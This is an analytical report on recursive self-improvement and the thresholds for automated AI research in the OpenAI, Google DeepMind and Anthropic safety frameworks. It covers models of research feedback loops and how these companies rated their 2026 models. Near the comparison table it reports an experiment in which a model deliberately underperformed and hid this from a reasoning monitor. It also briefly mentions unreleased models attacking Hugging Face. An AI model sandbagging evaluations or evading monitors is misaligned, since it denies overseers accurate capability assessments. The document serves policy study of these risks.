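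Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the faster release schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can release more versions without improving its best model any faster.

Google's explanations for Argon, the first of those four models, are harder to reconcile. Decrypt reports that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score on the internal index to more compute and organisational investment, while Kavukcuoglu emphasised AI's help in explaining the whole series. Outsiders can't tell how much each factor contributed without a breakdown of the gains by cause.

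## Whether there is a critical point to recognise

Researchers disagree about whether there is a critical point for a company to overlook. Eth and Davidson think there may be one, past which AI systems would improve their own software faster and faster without extra chips or staff. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects rapid progress but thinks the feedback loop of AI improving AI is far too weak to sustain itself. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Mechanize expect a shortage of compute to hold the loop back. On these views, progress may be fast, but there is no critical point. Toner and colleagues are worried either way, because they expect oversight to weaken and the time available to react to shrink well before AI does all the research.

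### Returns to research

The feedback loop speeds up only if better software adds research effort faster than improvements get harder to find. Whether it does depends on the returns to software research, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far, doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort has to quadruple before efficiency doubles.

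Suppose AI does all the research at a company with a fixed stock of chips. When its software becomes twice as efficient, it can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. The next doubling of efficiency, however, takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

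When r = 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

In the next table, software efficiency doubles once a year while people do the research, but the first doubling after full automation takes two months.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
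| 2 | 2 months | 1.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 5.1 months |
| 1 | 2 months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 months |

At r = 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into seven months. That cannot happen, so something outside the formula, such as the time needed to train a model, would have to slow the process down. At r = 0.5, automation speeds up progress at first, but by the fourth doubling progress is slower than it was before automation.

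Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast software had improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which implies an r above 1. They concluded that the first systems able to fully automate AI research might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

Estimates of r vary widely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that effort triples every year, so r is exactly 1 if efficiency also triples. But the estimates they collect of yearly efficiency growth range from a factor of 1.5 for small models, through 2.5 for the largest ones, to 10 for the whole development process, which would put r at about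 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1. The studies do not all measure the same thing, but the range covers both a burst of progress that fades and an explosion.

Anyone estimating r also has to wait for the data. The calculation works best when progress has been steady for years, and progress would stop being steady if the loop began to accelerate it. Public figures for training compute have been uncertain since 2024, and companies do not publish what they spend on running AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than the estimates assume.

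### Whether the loop sustains itself now

Eth and Davidson's question is what happens once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could sustain itself earlier, while people still do part of the work. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

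r × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They set r at 1 and the last number at 6.5, so each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made its research at least 15% more productive.

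Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. In spring 2026, its staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, a compound gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it covers only labour, so the true figure is probably below 9%. But an average over 16 points may not show a recent rise. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

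The 15% is only as reliable as the estimate of r it is based on. If r were 2.1, each point would need to add only about 7%, so the 9% would already be enough. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's co-authors wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration might also be temporary. If a kernel already runs at half its theoretical maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress may then require a different kind of improvement. Or the acceleration might stay inside AI research, with models getting much better at improving algorithms but not at most other jobs. Economic statistics would then show very little of it.

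Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition. He divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further research gets harder, which gives a ratio that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each gain leads to a bigger one in the next development cycle, and below 1 its effects die away.

In Burtsev's model, nothing conspicuous happens when the reproduction number passes 1. Suppose a year of progress makes further research 2.7 times as hard, and improvements take six months to feed back into research. By his equations, a small extra gain would take more than ten years to double at a reproduction number of 1.1, but only about 16 months at 2. Fast progress also does not prove that a company has passed the critical point, because in the simplest version of the model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds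 up progress without changing the reproduction number.

The number can also be above 1 for the industry while below 1 at every company, because companies learn from one another's improvements. Companies that each apply the threshold only to themselves would miss this.

### Why there may be only a slope

Erdil objects that testing ideas takes compute, which raises the value r must exceed before progress accelerates. If labour and experiment compute have equal weight, as in the three-step calculation, and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers makes research only 1.4 times as fast, so r has to exceed 2.

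Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, which would lower the critical value of r again. If doubling software efficiency also lets a company run twice as many experiments, then labour and compute have both effectively doubled, and the critical value returns to 1.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments can stay small. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, they can't turn efficiency gains into more experiments as easily. Some evidence suggests they do, since algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. An improvement that works only at large scale is of little use to a company whose compute has stopped growing.

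Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily the companies could substitute researchers for compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A better test would be to give teams inside a company random amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

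Using Cunningham and colleagues' model, Naam finds that the loop as a whole would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He also argues that ideas are getting harder to find and that companies need exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace.

Cunningham and colleagues' own figures, 9% against 15%, imply a much smaller shortfall. Much of the gap could come from labour uplift. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 amounts to a rise in research effort of about 1.6 times if labour has half the weight, which makes the loop about five times too weak, in line with Naam. Cotra's later estimate of about 10 amounts to a rise of 3.2 times and a shortfall of only about a factor of two. (Both calculations spread the gain over the same 16 ECI points, although the newest models have gained more.)

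Naam wrote in September that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's November finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace is evidence against his view, though a doubling falls short of runaway acceleration. He says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published the essay, is agnostic because the case needs so many assumptions.

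Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the loop can work without people. AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer, and copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software, but they kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how much it was speeding up their work.

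### Danger on either side of the critical point

A loop with r below 1 fizzles out, but it can still be dangerous. In the example with r = 0.5, software becomes eight times as efficient in the first 14 months after automation. That would have taken three years at the old pace, so a company's safety staff would have much less time to cope with the change. Conversely, in Burtsev's model, a loop just above the critical point could build up for years before it endangered anyone.

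Smith, commenting on the debate with Naam, thinks AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably become strongly superhuman in most or all of them, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion.

The critical point is a poor basis for a company's threshold, even if it exists. How much danger people are in depends on how capable the systems are, how fast they are changing and how well people can check them, and gradual changes in all three can increase it. Krystal Jackson takes a similar approach in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit. She asks how to tell true recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, but also what risks it poses today and which ways of setting it up call for stronger safeguards.

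The critical point still matters for deciding what to do after an alarm. A company can tighten security and wait if progress is about to slow, but waiting makes the problem worse if progress is about to accelerate.

### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Many people call the event to watch for "recursive self-improvement", but they define it differently. METR's note sorts the definitions into three groups.

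| Definition | Who uses it | Whether AI had met it by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes in any way to improving AI | Andrej Karpathy, Elon Musk | Yes. AlphaEvolve had shortened Gemini's training by 2025 |
| The feedback makes growth faster than exponential | AI researcher Nathan Lambert | Probably not, on Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures |
| AI improves itself with full autonomy | Anthropic | No. People still directed or supervised the work |

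Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes an AI system that designs a better one, which designs a better one in turn. This description leaves open how much people may help. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), sets a far stricter standard, under which a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement.

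OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 57.9% on the company's "RSI Index" (for recursive self-improvement) in July 2026, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. The tasks include fixing research systems, speeding up kernels and helping to improve another model. *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述*, a survey by 赵志民 (2026) on the Chinese site 虎嗅网, explains that the index measures whether a model can take part in AI research, not whether the improved model is better at making the next improvement. A score of 57.9% does not mean that OpenAI is 57.9% of the way to recursive self-improvement.

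### Levels instead of a line

Some researchers divide self-improving AI into levels instead of defining a single threshold. In September 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), 35 Chinese researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other institutions proposed five such levels. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* explains that people still lead development at the lower levels and AI takes over more of it at the higher ones. 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026) distinguishes a model that only corrects itself by checking its own answers from one that comes closer to recursion by improving the research method and passing it on to a successor.

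Other scales appeared at about the same time. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) both have levels from 0 to 3. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) has levels from 0 to 5 for robots, and *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) tests a robot agent on a similar scale. The 虎嗅网 column *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) proposes five levels for regulators. A claim that a system has reached "level 3" is therefore unclear unless it names the scale.

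| Scheme | Top level | What level 3 means |
|---|---:|---|
| *Vision in the Era of Agents* | 3 | AI revises the method by which it updates itself |
| *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* | 3 | Controlled tests show that the revised method learns better |
| *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* | 5 | Improvements carry over to other tasks |
| 虎嗅网 | 5 | AI proposes hypotheses and changes its own structure |
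| Epoch AI's task ratings | 5 | AI does large parts of a task under close direction |

A scale with five levels has four boundaries, and each can be as vague as a single threshold. Under the regulatory scheme, a company needs a special licence and continuous audits at level 4, where AI carries out most of the research and development. The hypothetical laboratory in which AI wrote 90% of the code but led 15% of the projects could argue that it was still at level 3.

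One advantage of the scheme over a single threshold is that its duties begin in stages. A company has to isolate its systems and keep logs at level 2, then accept outside testing at level 3, so misjudging whether it has reached one level does less harm than it would if every duty began at once.

Precise tests can make the borders between levels clearer, at least for small systems. The robot agent worked in a simulation, ran on a language model that never changed, and could rewrite only the text the model read. The experimenters fixed their criteria for the upper levels in advance and hid the evaluator from the agent. The agent reached level 3. At level 4, where an agent must improve its own method of improvement, it adopted one change, but the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance variation between runs. It failed a safety criterion for level 5 because its revised instructions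 led the robot to touch the table in two test episodes. If the level 4 result is unclear for one simulated robot, a company with thousands of agents and staff should expect unclear results too.

### What researchers would watch for

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Interviewees at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to such automation through steady improvement, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher criticised the "all or nothing view" and expected the change to be much more gradual. The sample was not random, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

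Field and colleagues also asked the researchers what milestones would show that progress was about to speed up. The researchers mentioned coding ability most often. Some would watch for AI that could complete 40-hour tasks, one for an uplift of 10 among AI researchers, and another for 10,000 lines of entirely correct code.

It is already hard to say which of these milestones AI has passed, even though they sound concrete. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but often failed at complex debugging. Anthropic has reached an uplift of 10 by Cotra's estimate but not by Kwa's. A company that had adopted either milestone as its threshold could now argue that AI had crossed it or that it had not.

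The researchers were split on "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from companies or governments. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger people care about. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a model can reach it and be harmless, or become dangerous without reaching it. Another researcher said that a line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless. Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far automation had gone. Reports would help outsiders see gradual change as well as sudden jumps, but somebody would still have to decide when to act on them.

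Forecasters have estimated the probability of a sharp change. In August 2025, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) took part in METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They estimated how likely effective compute was to start growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

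Both figures now look low. Little more than a year later, METR found the doubling in pace at Anthropic, with most of the period still to run. But the forecasts were for a tripling, and METR measured capabilities at only one company, whereas Google's internal index showed no such change. Other forecasts concern different events and dates. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance of AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028. A simple model in METR's *Notes* from February puts 99% automation of AI research at around 2032.

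Even in 2029 it may be hard to tell whether the pilot study's forecasters were right, because measuring effective compute depends on training figures that companies have mostly stopped publishing.

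## How company safety frameworks define the threshold

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set two thresholds for automated AI research, and Anthropic had two until it revised them in 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve AI developers with published safety policies, but such a policy need not cover AI research. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's covered malicious use and loss of control, and the company judged loss of control partly by how often a model gave dishonest answers on the MASK benchmark. Neither company had set a threshold for automating its own research.

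### OpenAI: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) made AI self-improvement one of three "tracked categories", alongside hacking and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI had previously included self-improvement in a broader category called model autonomy, but separated it because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and the harm might be impossible to undo. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework, which dates from April 2025, was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

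A model reaches the High level if its impact is equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with what researchers had in 2024. An assistant leaves the researcher in charge, so this level covers partial automation. If each assistant gets as much done as the researcher, labour doubles, and by the three-step calculation capabilities improve about 1.2 times as fast. The true figure is probably lower, because an assistant provides parallel rather than serial uplift.

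High is an early-warning threshold. By the time a model reaches it, OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the next level. The only specific requirement is to protect the model with security controls that meet a "High" standard. For hacking, the High level also requires safeguards against misuse before release and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use.

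OpenAI describes the Critical level as recursive self-improvement, or fully automated AI research. Either of two indicators meets the threshold. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a rate the company can sustain for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

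A fivefold speedup is a very demanding test. By the three-step calculation, software progress would have to be nine times as fast, which requires an 81-fold labour uplift. Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up could then be little more than 1% of the original total. People might still choose the projects, but only if that had never taken much of their time.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. The evidence includes scores on tests with pass marks set in advance, but the decision also depends on "holistic judgment".

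OpenAI assesses a model before releasing it, or when the company starts using a much more capable agent internally. A significant change in how it deploys an existing model can also require a new assessment. But if researchers give an agent they already use a little more work each week, it is unclear when OpenAI would have to reassess it.

### Google DeepMind: acceleration and automation

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one threshold for an effect and another for a capability. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" once people have used it to accelerate AI development and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same total cost.

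Google's acceleration level covers partial automation because it applies no matter how much of the work people still do. But Google gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for "historical rates". OpenAI guards better against a shifting baseline by fixing its own at 2024.

The automation level has ambiguities too. "Any team" most naturally means every team, but if it meant at least one, an AI system that replaced a single kernel-writing team would meet the threshold. The cost condition also excludes a system that could replace every team at three times the price, even though a company in a hurry might pay that much. Such a system could later cross the threshold because computing became cheaper, without gaining any new ability.

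Google may use information about its own progress, as well as test results, to assess the risk from automating AI research. With hacking or weapons, outsiders may get more out of a model than Google's testers did, but Google doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does itself. Information about its progress is useful for detecting gradual automation, which may show up in a company's records before it does in a test.

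Google also sets "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before it reaches the dangerous level. If a model reaches one and staff judge that it is still far from the dangerous level and the risk is acceptable, they may update the alert threshold. This makes sense if the first setting was too cautious, but it can also let the standard drift, as happened with the space shuttle's O-rings.

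Google's consequences are milder than OpenAI's halt. Google recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. It also requires a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. Development can continue in the meantime. Google may also accept weaker security if it matches what other companies use for similar models, and it says the whole industry must adopt level 4.

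An "appropriate governance function" at Google makes the decision. The framework's one-paragraph governance section does not name a committee or official. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April update, describes the update as an improvement overall but criticises the thin governance section and the reliance on internal judgement.

### Anthropic's earlier levels

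Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have two levels for AI research. A model reached AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It reached AI R&D-5 if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration" in effective compute. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's leading model had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A dramatic acceleration meant doubling that pace, so that two years of growth happened in one, an increase of more than 1,000-fold (35 × 35). The policy's 2026 wording kept the factor of two.

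AI R&D-4 came early in the process, because AI would presumably replace junior researchers before senior ones. But the junior job was changing. An entry-level researcher in 2024 wrote and debugged a lot of code, whereas one hired in 2026 may spend the day directing agents that do this. AI could take over everything the 2024 recruit did without being able to replace the 2026 recruit. A company could avoid this problem by listing the original job's tasks and testing AI against them.

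### The thresholds compared

| Threshold | Capability or effect | Leading or lagging | Partial automation | Who declares it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Effect on researchers | Leading | Covered | OpenAI's leadership | High-standard security |
| OpenAI Critical: superhuman agent | Capability | Leading | Not covered | OpenAI's leadership | Halt until safeguards are specified |
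| OpenAI Critical: fivefold speed | Effect on progress | Lagging | Covered only if nearly complete | OpenAI's leadership | Halt until safeguards are specified |
| Google acceleration level 1 | Effect on progress | Lagging | Covered | Google's "governance function" | Level 3 security, safety case |
| Google automation level 1 | Capability | Leading | Not covered | Google's "governance function" | Level 4 security, safety case |
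| Anthropic AI R&D-4 (former) | Capability | Leading | Covered, if AI can do one whole junior job | Anthropic's leadership | Stronger security, written case on misalignment |
| Anthropic AI R&D-5 (former) | Effect on progress | Either, since a projection counted | Covered | Anthropic's leadership | Stronger security again |
| Meta and xAI (2025) | None for AI research | | | | |

A threshold defined by an effect on research progress will be recognized late, because the effect takes months to measure. Companies can test for a capability sooner, but the result depends on the model doing its best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told the model to underperform on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases on one set of questions and none on a software engineering benchmark. OpenAI concluded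 that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this. The experiment shows only that the model can do this when told to, but a threshold that depends on test scores is still vulnerable to that ability.

### A hard case: progress 1.6 times as fast

At a hypothetical company, AI does most research tasks, people still choose the projects, and capabilities improve 1.6 times as fast as in 2024. Each year therefore brings more than 19 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The three-step calculation gives software progress 2.2 times as fast and a labour uplift of about 4.8.

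| Threshold | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Yes | One assistant each would give an uplift of about 2 at most |
| OpenAI Critical | No | People choose the projects, and 1.6 is far below 5 |
| Google acceleration level 1 | Unclear | "Substantially" has no number |
| Google automation level 1 | Probably not | Most teams still need someone to choose their projects |
| Anthropic AI R&D-4 (former) | Probably | Junior researchers seldom choose projects, but AI must do the whole job |
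| Anthropic AI R&D-5 (former) | No | Effective compute would grow about 300-fold a year, short of 1,000-fold |

Only OpenAI's High level clearly applies, and it requires only better security. The two levels in OpenAI's framework correspond to roughly 1.2 and 5 times the 2024 pace, so the company would meet no further threshold there if the pace then rose to twice the old rate, and later to three or four times.

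OpenAI says it will start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and that models "forecasted" to reach Critical also need extra safeguards. This allows it to act early. But if automation is gradual, OpenAI would have to forecast that progress will accelerate much further, and researchers disagree about whether it will.

Google's managers would instead have to decide whether 1.6, a borderline case, counts as "substantially". If they declared that the threshold had been crossed, Google would have to strengthen its security and prepare a safety case, but the pace could stay the same.

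### Objections to OpenAI's Critical level

The 2026 essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level comes too late, that OpenAI certifies itself, and that nobody could measure whether the level had been crossed.

The essay's main argument is a calculation of how much progress a company could make before the lagging indicator applies. If "several months" means six, a company moving at five times the 2024 pace will make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time, which the essay rounds up to about three. This assumes the pace jumps to fivefold overnight and stays there. If it instead climbed steadily over a year, that year would add another three years' worth, for a total of five and a half years of progress in 18 months. If "several" means three months, the fivefold period alone would produce a year and a quarter of progress.

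The essay argues that the leading indicator, an agent that surpasses the best human researchers, would arrive too late to be a warning. This seems too quick, because OpenAI might recognise such an agent in testing, before it had done months of research. A stronger objection is that OpenAI gives no test for "superhuman", so its staff could still be arguing about whether an agent qualified when it was already at work.

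The lagging indicator is no better defined. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example of a generational improvement, and four weeks as an example of making one five times faster, which implies that the step took about 20 weeks. That is close to the 19 weeks between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025. But the gap was 14 weeks from the preview of o1 in September 2024 to the announcement of o3 that December, and only 15 days from o1's full release to that announcement. A fifth of the original time could therefore be anything from three days to nearly four weeks.

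On self-certification, the essay cites the safety report for GPT-5.5, which outside organisations had tested for biological and hacking abilities but not for self-improvement. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that SecureBio had tested GPT-6 Astra on biology and Irregular had tested it on hacking, but again listed no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

The essay also objects to a clause it calls an escape hatch, which allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The clause is narrower than that name suggests, because OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. However, OpenAI would make that judgement itself while under pressure to keep up.

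As a replacement, the essay proposes that companies halt development when the time horizon of AI systems, as METR measures it at a 50% success rate, passes two months. That is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading AI conference. An independent body would decide whether systems had passed the threshold. Two months is somewhat arbitrary, as the essay acknowledges, but the rule at least puts a number on a gradual change and takes the decision away from the company. Its weakness is that a time horizon measures ability on a set of tasks, so passing two months may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a large acceleration in research.

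### The case for a high bar

The best argument for a fivefold threshold is that OpenAI has promised to halt development if it is crossed. Halting would cost the company a great deal, and a false alarm would make managers less willing to act on the next one, so OpenAI needs to be confident that the acceleration is real.

Measurements of progress are noisy. The essay cites an Epoch AI estimate that the efficiency of initial model training doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months, a threefold range on one of the best-studied trends. Comparing estimates from opposite ends of this range would show a tripling in pace even if nothing had changed. That error is well above a twofold threshold but below a fivefold one. The essay suggests that even a fivefold change might be hard to detect, since recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, where measurements are worse.

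Suppose a company's true pace never changes, but the company measures it every quarter and the readings are typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance of at least one false alarm in three years under each rule is as follows.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---:|
| One reading of at least 2 times the old pace | 41% |
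| Two such readings in a row | 2% |
| One reading of at least 5 times the old pace | Under 0.1% |

A high threshold prevents false alarms, but so does waiting for a second reading. OpenAI requires progress to be five times as fast and to stay that fast for several months, and the duration requirement alone would remove most of the noise. The 2% figure is optimistic, because an index that reads too high in one quarter may well read too high in the next. Even so, the risk of false alarms is a better reason to wait several months than to require a fivefold speedup.

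How much harm a false alarm does also depends on the response it triggers. A framework could require a company to bring in outside evaluators when progress reaches twice its old pace, and to halt development only at five times the old pace. A false alarm at the lower threshold would do little harm. OpenAI's framework has no such intermediate step.

### How OpenAI rated its 2026 models

OpenAI's self-improvement ratings for its models changed during 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, none of the three models in that family reached High. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, did not reach it either. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on November 17, reached High but GPT-6.2 Sol did not.

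For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used five tests:

- finding the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix
- writing fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model on a single chip
- improving an existing open model within five hours, also on a single chip
- solving 72 machine-learning problems in the style of public competitions

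Astra scored 78% on the bugs. OpenAI said this was below the level that would indicate High capability, but did not give that level in its written account. OpenAI chose debugging partly because it expects this skill to improve early as models get better at research.

These tests fit the threshold poorly. OpenAI defines High by a model's impact on every researcher in the company, but all five tests measure what the model can do alone on tasks with checkable answers. None measures how much the model speeds up OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had relevant records and used some of them in its September report on research acceleration.

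OpenAI announced the "automated research intern" three days after it had placed GPT-6 Astra below High. The two are formally consistent, because an intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer. But if coding agents were helping OpenAI's researchers as much as Kwa estimated they helped Anthropic's in the spring, those researchers may have had the equivalent of an assistant each well before November.

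OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess High self-improvement from a set of "additional informational assessments". The safeguards part of the card also includes a threat model for self-improvement, which the GPT-6 card did not. Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), has a separate section on that threat model.

OpenAI noticed and declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed the High threshold, but under the company's framework this added no specific duty. The model was also rated High for biological and chemical capabilities, which already calls for the same standard of security, and Critical for hacking, which calls for more.

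### What happened at Critical in hacking

No company has declared a Critical level in self-improvement, so the nearest precedent is OpenAI's handling of hacking capabilities. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) noted that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. That gap became urgent in July 2026, after unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how its threshold worked.

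In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra. In September, it used less cautious wording for self-improvement, concluding that Astra did not even reach High.

OpenAI then wrote the missing safeguards. It encrypted saved copies of the model, isolated them more strictly and monitored all use of the model with tools. In practice, "halt further development" meant pausing only the work that didn't yet comply while the company put these protections in place. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the first preliminary evidence.

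The same response would do less to reduce the risk from self-improvement. If the danger comes from the speed of the research, moving the work to other models, as OpenAI did, leaves much of the danger in place.

### Google's finding on Gemini 4

Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration, which indicates that Argon had not reached the acceleration level. The model was further from the automation level, since most code changes still needed a person's help.

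Google's evidence suits its threshold better than OpenAI's five tests suit its High threshold, because Google looked at whether its own progress had sped up. If Google's framework had used "twice" instead of "substantially", the company could have used the steady rise in its internal index to rule out a crossing with some confidence. With the current wording, outsiders can't tell how much faster progress would have to be before Google declared the threshold crossed.

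## Anthropic's factor-of-two threshold in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, unlike Google's, is numerical, and applies when AI progress reaches twice its previous pace. In 2026, the company's own estimate came very close to that. Outside evaluators then studied its internal data for eleven weeks and found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July.

### The rule and its revisions

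Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, and revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since July 8, has a single threshold for automated research. It covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. Anthropic currently assesses models only on AI research, where it thinks they are probably strongest and easiest to assess.

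Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of these is true:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five
- the pace of AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because AI has automated AI research

The dispute is about the acceleration route, which covers partial automation. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" capabilities improving twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, substantially explains the doubling, and that progress will accelerate further if the trend continues.

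Anthropic changed this definition twice in under five months. It described the April changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, though some altered the substance. Version 3.4 considered a case in which AI makes research go twice as fast as people could manage alone, but ideas have become so hard to find that people alone would manage only half the old pace. Progress would then continue at the old rate. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and it concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

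This reasoning makes sense if the danger comes from speed. It works less well for the oversight gap, because AI at the company in this example does a lot of research that people have to check, even though the pace has not changed. Under version 3.4, the company would meet the threshold only when AI could replace its whole research staff.

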